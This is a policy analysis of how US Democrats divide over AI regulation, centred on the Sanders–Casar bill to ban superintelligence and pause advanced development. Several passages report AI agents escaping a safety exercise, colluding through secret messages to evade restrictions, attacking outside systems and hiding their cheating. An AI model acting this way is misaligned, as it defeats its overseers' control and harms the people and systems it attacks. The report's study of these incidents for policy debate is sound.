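# How the Democratic Party is divided over AI, and why most of it has not backed a pause

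## The wings of the Democratic Party and what a pause would mean

Democrats in the United States broadly agree that the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) more tightly than it does now. They disagree about how tightly, and above all about whether the law should impose a pause, which would stop companies from developing more capable systems until the companies meet stated safety conditions.

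The question became practical on November 3, 2026, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. In the Senate, they and the two independents who sit with them will hold 56 of 100 seats, a gain of nine. In the House of Representatives, they will hold at least 260 of 435, with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Senate victory to voters' frustration with President Donald Trump, so the result is weak evidence of what those voters want done about AI. The incoming class is also politically mixed. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, counted at least five winners backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, who will join moderates such as James Talarico of Texas and Roy Cooper of North Carolina.

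Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing many AI bills. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, described plans to shield households from the electricity costs of data centers, require independent testing of advanced models, and settle when an AI company is liable for harm. Chuck Schumer of New York, the incoming Senate majority leader, named energy costs among his priorities. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation. None of these plans is a pause, which only part of the party's left wants. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked for a pause to be at the top of the agenda "on day one", according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government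 Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins thought it an open question whether moderates would follow.

Trump could also veto any of these bills. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from an administration with a hands-off policy on AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so even a united party would need at least 11 Republican senators and 28 Republican representatives. Control of committees would help Democrats more in the short run, because they could call AI executives to testify under oath. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president, and that Democrats could try to attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year.

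### The wings

Accounts of the party usually divide it into wings, meaning loose groups of politicians, organizations and writers who share priorities. Nobody formally joins one.

The main figures among progressives who want a pause are Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats in Congress. These progressives believe AI companies are racing to build systems that humans may be unable to control. Sanders told the Associated Press in an interview, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

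Abundance Democrats want government to remove obstacles to building housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology. From that perspective, a halt to AI looks like another shortage the country would impose on itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation is a think tank, not a Democratic organization, but its president, Daniel Castro, made an argument that fits this wing in its response to Sanders. He said more capable AI could speed up medicine and research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

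The labor wing, made up of unions and their allies in office, is mainly concerned with who loses work to AI, who collects the gains, and whether workers get a say. Its largest organization is the AFL-CIO, a national federation of unions.

Anti-monopoly progressives see concentrated corporate power as the main problem and antitrust law and regulation as the main remedy. They can be as hostile to the AI companies as Sanders is and still distrust talk of catastrophe. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, for example, an article in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why anyone should panic when existing laws were available. They also suggested that heavy spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, could be the real reason for a slowdown.

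Safety-focused legislators write bills aimed mainly at catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts are two of the most active. Their proposals would let AI development continue under conditions.

Many Democrats fit several of these descriptions. Representative Ro Khanna of California represents Silicon Valley and helped write the law that subsidizes American chip factories, a policy close to the abundance program. He also co-chaired Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign and belongs to the Progressive Caucus. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) quotes Khanna calling for a federal AI agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Those demands would suit the safety-focused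 legislators. Sanders is also hard to classify. In June 2026 he proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI firms and pay dividends to the public, a plan that works best if those firms keep growing.

### What each policy would stop

People on all sides use "pause" for policies that do quite different things. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would stop a company from doing the day after it became law.

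Under a pause on development, an AI company could no longer work toward a model more capable than the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time). Engineers would have to stop a training run partway. A pause would not by itself take existing models off the market, and it would end once the law's conditions were met. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, ties the end of its pause to a new federal regulator having rules and model reviews in place.

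A ban on superintelligence, unlike a pause, would be permanent. It would bar companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. The immediate effect would depend on how lawmakers defined the term. Engineers could continue their current work if the threshold were high, but a low threshold could extend the ban to models close to release or already on sale. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.

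A data center moratorium restricts buildings but not software. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced by Sanders in March, would immediately stop companies from building new AI data centers, finishing those under construction, or upgrading existing ones. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or server racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws providing for, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release, protection of consumers' electricity bills, a local right to refuse new centers, and union jobs at the sites. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Meanwhile, companies could still train any model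 on their existing machines. The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether they could put newer chips in those machines.

A less-discussed clause in the same bill would stop American firms from exporting chips and computers for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws.

Licensing means that a company may not develop or release a model without government approval. Once the law took effect, a company could not release even a finished model until a regulator approved it. If the law created a new regulator and took effect at once, licensing would work as a pause until the agency opened, because nobody could approve a model before then. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation program, with a fine of at least $1 million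 a day for violations. The bill is milder than licensing because it requires participation in the program, not the government's approval.

A law granting emergency shutdown powers would not require companies to stop anything on the day it took effect. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill of this kind, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the top AI firms to slow or shut down a model that the government considers too dangerous. Companies could no longer run a powerful model that they have no technical means of throttling or switching off.

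Audits and incident reporting leave companies the most freedom. They could train and release models as before, but they would have to let outsiders judge their safety too and disclose serious failures. A draft bill from Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte takes this approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists "independent verification organization" and "critical safety incident" among its defined terms.

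### Preemption and Trump's order

Another dispute, which affects all of these policies, is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has done little about AI, so many of the binding rules that companies face come from the states. A federal law that preempted those rules could replace them with stronger ones or simply remove them.

There is a serious argument for it. A company trains one model for the whole country, and fifty sets of state rules may conflict. For a Democrat in the minority, giving up some state laws for a few years may also have looked like the only way to get Republicans to accept federal audits. Bills from the other side would have required larger concessions for less in return. AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) covers one such bill, from September 2025, which combined a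 federal plan for American leadership in AI with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and called for legislation to preempt them. An executive order cannot set aside a state statute; only a court or Congress can. Preemption therefore went from a technical question about federalism to a test of loyalty, because a Democrat who voted for it would be giving Trump what he could not get by executive order.

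Trahan ran into it in June 2026, when critics attacked her draft with Obernolte before it was public. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. On the day of its release, the House Democrats' own commission on AI, which Lieu leads with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, refused to support it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, among the opponents of the draft's preemption clause, though these groups have very different worries about AI. Trahan defended the draft as a way to meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". Lieu agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted consensus first, and said that the commission spoke only for itself and not for the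 party's leaders. The commission was to have its own framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by the end of the year.

### How the argument moved in 2026

When Sanders introduced the data center moratorium on March 25, the party's AI debate was mostly about jobs, electricity and who would profit.

In July, attention turned to loss of control. OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident it called "unprecedented", involving two of its most advanced models, and House lawmakers introduced the Kill Switch Act within days, on July 23. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the models as having escaped. From July 30 into September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

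On September 3, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

Five days later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post drew 176 million views. Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected officials had responded by calling for legislation, according to another X user quoted by Beeton. They included two governors, seven senators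 and thirteen representatives, and all but three were Democrats.

The best-known Democrats who responded, all of whom may run for president in 2028, shared Coxon's alarm but did not take up Sanders's remedy. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut accused the companies of a blind race to build a "death machine", then proposed a regulatory system that would let the research continue. Khanna wanted certification. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois called for immediate action from the industry and Washington. The day after the resignation, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI bills, including rules for independent assessments and audits, the kind of state law that preemption could erase. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, said on television that Sunday that he agreed AI threatens humanity, and recommended federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation.

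Congress did not act. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Sanders and Casar published the details of their bill on September 23, and Sanders pressed Democrats running in the midterms to take a position. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to ask about their security practices and any cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers had not intended.

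The election was on November 3, and technology shares fell sharply two days later, partly on fears that the new Congress would slow AI development. On November 25, after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the AI companies, leading Democrats again demanded restrictions (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

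## Sanders, Casar and the bill to pause advanced AI

Sanders came to the idea of a pause through data centers. On March 25, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, which they also meant to slow AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Developers use growing amounts of computing power to train better models, so a shortage of data centers would eventually slow AI progress.

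The two sponsors gave different reasons. Ocasio-Cortez talked about harms people could already see, such as immigration agents using AI to surveil Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills. Sanders talked about the speed of the change and said he feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for it, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

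The bill addresses both sets of worries. Before construction could resume, Congress would have to adopt policies that require federal approval of AI products, protect electricity customers, prevent AI from displacing workers, make the companies share their wealth with the public, keep new data centers from worsening climate change, and deny those centers any government subsidy. In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, and could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. Congress would in effect have to enact much of the left's economic program before anyone could finish a data center. That is an odd design for a safety measure, since a dispute over subsidies could prolong the moratorium long after lawmakers had agreed on how to test models.

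The findings that open the moratorium bill foreshadow the later bill. The U.S. Senate text quotes the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public accepts it. The moratorium bill itself proposed neither a pause on training nor a ban on superintelligence.

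Over the summer Sanders moved closer to both. On August 10, after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to disclose that their models had broken into outside systems, he wrote to three AI chief executives. On September 3 he and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the full bill on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The sponsors' summary includes none of the economic conditions from March, such as the use of union labor. Sanders was still making the case in a Senate floor speech in early December.

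### What the bill would ban

The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence, one based on general ability and the other on danger.

The sponsors changed the first definition during September. In the summary that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, it covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The version in the introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This is much narrower, because it excludes a machine that merely equals people and because "most" is a higher bar than "a broad range".

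The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It requires no minimum level of general intelligence, so a narrow system that could do this would count. In the September 3 summary, disempowerment included overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government. The summary also covered systems that someone could easily modify to meet the definition, which would stop a developer from escaping the ban by leaving out a last, simple training step.

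Most of the bill's practical reach comes from a third category, systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three others: helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

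These verbs cover more than the AI labs. An investor who funds such a system would break the law, and a university that keeps a copy of one on its servers apparently would too. The ban on deployment also covers use inside the company that built the system. AI companies use new models in their own research before they sell them, so a ban on public release alone would not cover the stage at which a model might help to build its successor.

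### The pause and what would end it

Alongside these permanent bans, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more computing operations. A well-funded company can easily reach this threshold. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at the 40 percent efficiency more typical of large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk.

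A regulator can check a threshold of this kind more easily than whether a model is intelligent, because computing power leaves records such as chip purchases and electricity bills. But the threshold is crude, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In a few years, a model below the threshold could be more capable than the models above it today. The precursor list would catch some of those models. Casar stressed that the bill would leave many AI systems alone and said he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" the technology might bring.

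The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. In this respect the bill is easier on the industry than the March moratorium, which only an act of Congress could lift. The pause seems at least as likely to last two years as six months. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. The AI department would be a cabinet department, so the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. It would also have to compete with AI companies for technical staff, and it would need to hire people before it could write its rules.

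The condition also gives the president a great deal of control. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant or, as Trump presumably would, end it by quickly filling the department with people who favored weak rules. The sponsors' summary calls for "model review processes to ensure safe and secure development", but the same administration would judge whether its processes ensured this.

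### Life under the new department

After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, a license for the company as a whole. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Between those steps, the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise the system's destruction. A board of outside experts would give the department scientific and technical advice.

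Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so an executive who never wanted to build a forbidden system could be guilty for approving a training run they knew was fairly likely to produce one.

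The effect on safety testing is hard to predict. Refusing to look for dangerous traits might itself count as recklessness, which would push executives to test more. But a company that tested and found such a trait would then have an illegal system and proof that it was illegal. Much would depend on how the department treated companies that came forward.

The bill would require the AI department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence, and the September 3 summary names allied coordination and export controls as other tools. The domestic pause would not depend on reaching such an agreement. By contrast, the findings of the March bill quote two AI executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as open to slowing down if other countries did too. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry object to a mandatory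 pause without an international agreement, an objection that is mostly about China.

### Applying the bill to a current model

Anthropic's leading models make a good test case, because outsiders have measured them on the first trait in the precursor list.

It is uncertain whether current models meet the definition of superintelligence as introduced. They outperform most people at many mental tasks and do worse at others, and nobody has an agreed list of "domains" from which to count a majority. The sponsors' summary also does not say whether the comparison is with an average adult or a specialist. A model that writes software, translates dozens of languages and solves graduate-level mathematics is already ahead of an average adult in a great many fields, but it would have much further to go to outperform the best specialist in each field. On the second definition, nobody has publicly shown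 that any current model could disempower humanity, and the sponsors have not claimed that any particular model could.

In early November, according to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the earlier pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the pace without the extra help from AI would have been less than 1.5. That help has therefore made progress at least a third faster, and at most twice as fast. Judges could disagree about whether this is enough to "greatly accelerate" research, as the precursor list puts it.

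Reason's stronger objection is that the clause also covers a capacity to "automate" research, without requiring that it do so "greatly". In the press release for the bill's unveiling, the sponsors asserted that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run. A defense lawyer could reply that the clause concerns automating "the process" of AI research, meaning all of it, and that people still choose the questions and direct the work. That argument would be awkward for the sponsors to make, given their press release.

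The hacking trait is easier to decide because the clause depends on what a system can do, and the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed show that its models can hack. An OpenAI model would probably also trigger the clause on deception. The agents that broke out of a safety exercise and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, as Axios reported, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

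A model needs only one trait for the ban to apply. Read literally, the bill would therefore make it illegal for Anthropic to keep, use or sell its best models, which the pause alone would have left on the market. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair such models rather than delete them. But the department would not exist on the first day, so nobody could supervise the repairs.

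The complaint that the bill bans human-level AI, and not only superintelligence, has a similar basis. It was true of the September 3 summary, which said "match or exceed". Under that wording, when OpenAI's president remarked that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about the human level, he would have come close to admitting that the bill would ban it. The later wording only partly resolves the complaint. No human is good at most things, so a machine that performed like a competent professional in law, chemistry, accounting and a hundred other fields would beat every actual human in most of them, even if it was no better than a human specialist in any one. Any system at that level could surely also help with AI research, so the precursor list would still cover it.

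The sponsors could fix much of this by raising the thresholds or exempting models already in use, but they might not want to. If the danger lies in AI that improves AI, a ban that applied only to undisputed superintelligence would come too late, and a list of early warning signs has to include things that are already starting to happen.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar first argue that their bill would hold AI companies to their own promises. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites promises from three companies. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises.

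To show that the moment has come, they point to the OpenAI breakout. More than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. "We should obey collective," one message read. OpenAI didn't notice for nearly two weeks. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. He compared the possible result to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, and also named threats to democratic institutions and the financial system.

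The incident is strong evidence for part of this. A company that fails for two weeks to notice what a thousand of its agents are doing does not have them under control, and it should not be the only judge of when it must keep its promise to stop. The evidence for extinction is much weaker. Sanders said when he introduced the bill that scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. Yet the findings in his March bill quote Hinton, one of the most worried prominent scientists, as estimating a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Sanders could fairly answer that no government would license a power plant with a risk that high.

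Casar argues mainly by comparing advanced AI with other industries, calling it "less regulated than the average food truck". At the unveiling he said that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". A drug company, for example, cannot decide for itself that a new medicine is safe enough to sell, and an aircraft maker cannot certify its own plane based on a pledge.

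This is a good argument for requiring approval before release, but a weaker one for a pause, because Congress did not stop all pharmaceutical research while it set up drug regulation, and planes kept flying while it worked out how to certify them. Several of the Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have used the same comparisons to argue for certification without a halt. Sanders replies that AI is moving too fast for Congress to write the rules while development continues. In a statement that Stan quoted, he compared the industry to a car speeding toward a cliff, for which slowing down a little is not enough: "You hit the brakes." The case for the pause, unlike the case for the department, therefore depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive, which the comparison with food trucks cannot show.

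### A public stake in the companies

In June, between his two attempts to slow the AI industry down, Sanders proposed that the public own half of it. His bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil revenue. A one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock would finance it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

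The fund and the pause conflict. A dividend of $1,000 a year for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost about $340 billion annually. If the fund distributed 5 percent of its value each year, it would need to be worth $6.8 trillion, and the companies in which it held half the shares would need to be worth twice that. Investors value AI companies largely on the expectation that their models will keep improving, so an actual pause would presumably hurt their shares more than the fear of one did after the midterms. Every household would then have a financial reason to want the pause to end, and the government would be regulating companies whose profits it was paying out to voters.

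The two proposals can be reconciled. In both cases, Sanders objects that a few very rich people are making decisions that belong to the public. If the government's half of the shares came with votes, it could use them to slow a company down, as a pause would do by law. The pause would also let companies keep earning money from AI below the computing threshold and, setting aside the problem of the precursor list, from the models they already sell. Sharing those profits makes sense even if nobody trains a better model, because the existing ones can still put people out of work.

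The proposals fit the March bill better than the September one. Sharing the industry's wealth with the public was one of the conditions for lifting the data center moratorium, so the fund would have helped to end it. The fund has no similar link to the superintelligence ban. Sanders in effect has two programs, one for an AI industry that succeeds and one for an AI industry that becomes too dangerous to continue, and he has said little about which would take priority if they conflicted.

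### How far the support reaches

Some of the bill's supporters work for companies whose advanced AI development it would pause. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both addressed the proposed ban on developing superintelligence more than the rest of the bill. Scholz said such a ban would be a positive change for the foreseeable future, but that doesn't show what he thinks of the computing threshold or the precursor list.

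Not all advocates outside the AI companies backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he declined to endorse the ban and said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to end the AI race between companies and countries. His response suggests that the bill's breadth reduces support for it even among people who share its premise.

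Visible support in Congress is narrow. Sanders and Casar are the only sponsors named in their September 3 announcement and in Roll Call's account of the unveiling. Sanders had introduced the data center bill in March with no Senate cosponsors. Ansari also supports a pause, but that does not necessarily mean signing on to this bill.

There is little evidence that the bill is the policy of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, although Casar chairs it. Neither the announcement nor Roll Call's report mentions a caucus endorsement, and a chair can sponsor a bill without committing the other members. Fortune described the bill as a window into how the party's progressive wing is approaching AI. That is a reasonable reading of its leaders' approach, but it doesn't show how many members would vote for the bill.

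Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna illustrate the gap. Ocasio-Cortez led the House side of the data center moratorium, but Casar took that role for the superintelligence bill, and the September 3 announcement quotes only him and Sanders. Her reasons for the moratorium in March included the "existential harm" of AI to society, so she might well agree with them. But most of her examples concerned surveillance, deepfakes and electric bills, and someone can want to stop new data centers for those reasons without wanting to outlaw a class of models. Khanna, a member of the caucus, put out a statement on AI the day the bill was unveiled, but it called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" and was not about the bill. That statement and his proposal for mandatory certification place him nearer to those who would regulate frontier development than to those who would halt it.

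On this evidence, two leading progressives and some allies endorse the pause, but the progressive wing as a whole does not yet. There will soon be a chance to change that. Bills that have not passed expire with the current Congress in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and seek cosponsors again in a Congress that Democrats control.

Casar already seems to be considering a smaller version. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Republican support is plausible, since Sanders has allied with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, against data centers, and both men attended a conference on AI in Washington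 in September.

A skinny bill would not create a new cabinet department, and might not pause everything above a computing threshold. It would still need to define "recursive self-improvement." Reason notes that the term appears once in the September bill, which never defines it. When the interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he referred to that bill. The bill's nearest equivalent to a definition is its clause on automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which is also the clause most likely to cover models that companies use today.

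## Abundance Democrats and the case for growth

The abundance Democrats' program takes its name from *Abundance*, a March 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. These Democrats hope AI will speed up research in medicine, energy and most other fields. Casar wants to ban AI that designs better AI, but a model that is good at research in other fields may well be good at AI research too.

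Klein and Thompson argue that many of America's shortages result from policy choices. Homes are scarce in San Francisco largely because local rules make them hard to build. California voters approved money for a high-speed railway in 2008, but it has still not opened. Most of the rules that slow such projects began for good reasons. Environmental reviews, for example, helped people stop highways from cutting through their neighborhoods, but opponents of solar farms and power lines now use them to delay construction. Klein and Thompson mostly blame their own side, because Democrats govern many of the places where building is hardest.

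Abundance Democrats want a government that picks goals, pays for them and removes obstacles, including its own procedures, rather than a smaller one. One of their models is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the federal government bought COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. *Abundance* opens with a sketch of life in 2050, when AI has helped to shorten the workweek and the public shares the profits. Sanders has a similar aim for his wealth fund.

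For AI, the program starts with electricity. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) cites a projection that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. If supply cannot grow, data centers and households will compete for the same power, and bills will go up. But if utilities can add plants and lines quickly, a big new customer may even lower bills by paying part of the grid's fixed costs. From this point of view, a data center moratorium limits demand but does nothing to expand the grid.

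The Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, has an AI program along these lines. In 2025 it proposed "special compute zones", where data centers would get faster permits in return for meeting security standards. It also published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of projects for using AI to speed up science and to defend against the dangers AI creates. Its approach is to develop defenses faster rather than pause AI development.

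### What the abundance writers think of frontier AI

Klein took the idea of slowing AI seriously well before most Democrats. In a March 2023 column, *This Changes Everything*, he wrote that people would have to either adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable collective decision to slow it down, and that even both might not be enough. Two years later, in a passage quoted by Karpf, a critic, Klein saw "a good chance" that AI would turn out to be "the thing that matters" in this era.

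By 2026 Klein's emphasis had changed. "AI is here. It will be used," he wrote in a New York Times column of May 31, which another newspaper reprinted as *There's something else we should be worrying about*. He still called the dangers, including a loss of control, "real, or at least plausible", and considered policies against them essential, but he also wanted to discuss what AI could do for the public. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog post with an AI-written summary of the column, lists his proposals. They include a frontier-level model under public control, cheap computing power for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and government promises to buy AI tools that solve public problems, as Operation Warp Speed did for vaccines.

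None of this requires a position on a pause, but one proposal, a public frontier model, would conflict with one. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the training of that model as well as private ones, unless Congress added an exception.

Thompson has concentrated on what kind of technology AI is. In April, Thompson (2026) wrote in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* that the leading labs had shifted from speed to "paranoid caution", and that a shortage of customers had given way to a shortage of computing power. A month later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he discussed the claim by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the car. The abundance program suits a normal technology, because people can learn from its accidents and its benefits arrive sooner if government stops obstructing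 it. The program has much less to offer if people might not recover from the first serious accident.

Matthew Yglesias, whose newsletter *Slow Boring* is widely read among moderate Democrats, admitted in February that it was hard to write good articles without knowing whether AI was about to change everything. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, replied that AI would matter more than Bitcoin but that Yglesias had partly fallen for the hype. Yglesias has also written that most AI optimists are really "superintelligence skeptics" who expect another useful product and argue about AI as they argued about social media.

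Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *The Pacing of the Frontier* about an open letter in favor of pacing AI development. He wrote that the letter's opponents wanted AI to go fast but had a modest idea of fast. Most signers wanted progress at least that fast, with better medicine and science, and objected only to something far faster. So two people can agree completely about the value of growth and still disagree about a pause because only one of them expects superintelligence.

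In September, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answered a reader who favored slowing AI through an international agreement but feared that this would sink the economy. He explicitly set aside AI governance to address the economics, but he defended people with safety concerns against the label "doomer" and complained that optimists rarely bother to find out what those people believe.

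The clearest pro-growth case for a pause comes from outside the party. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to agree to temporarily halt frontier research. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the pause comes in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, GDP grows about 85 percent in 2032–33, and by the time of the pause it is growing so fast that governments have to cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a dividend supports the rest. Even Klein and Thompson did not imagine abundance on that scale, and few politicians would want to campaign on it.

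### The New Democrats' platform

Most of the elected officials closest to this wing belong to the New Democrat Coalition, a business-friendly group that had more than 100 House members in 2025. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, led work on the coalition's Innovation Agenda. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) described the agenda as an alternative to the AI plan Trump had just released.

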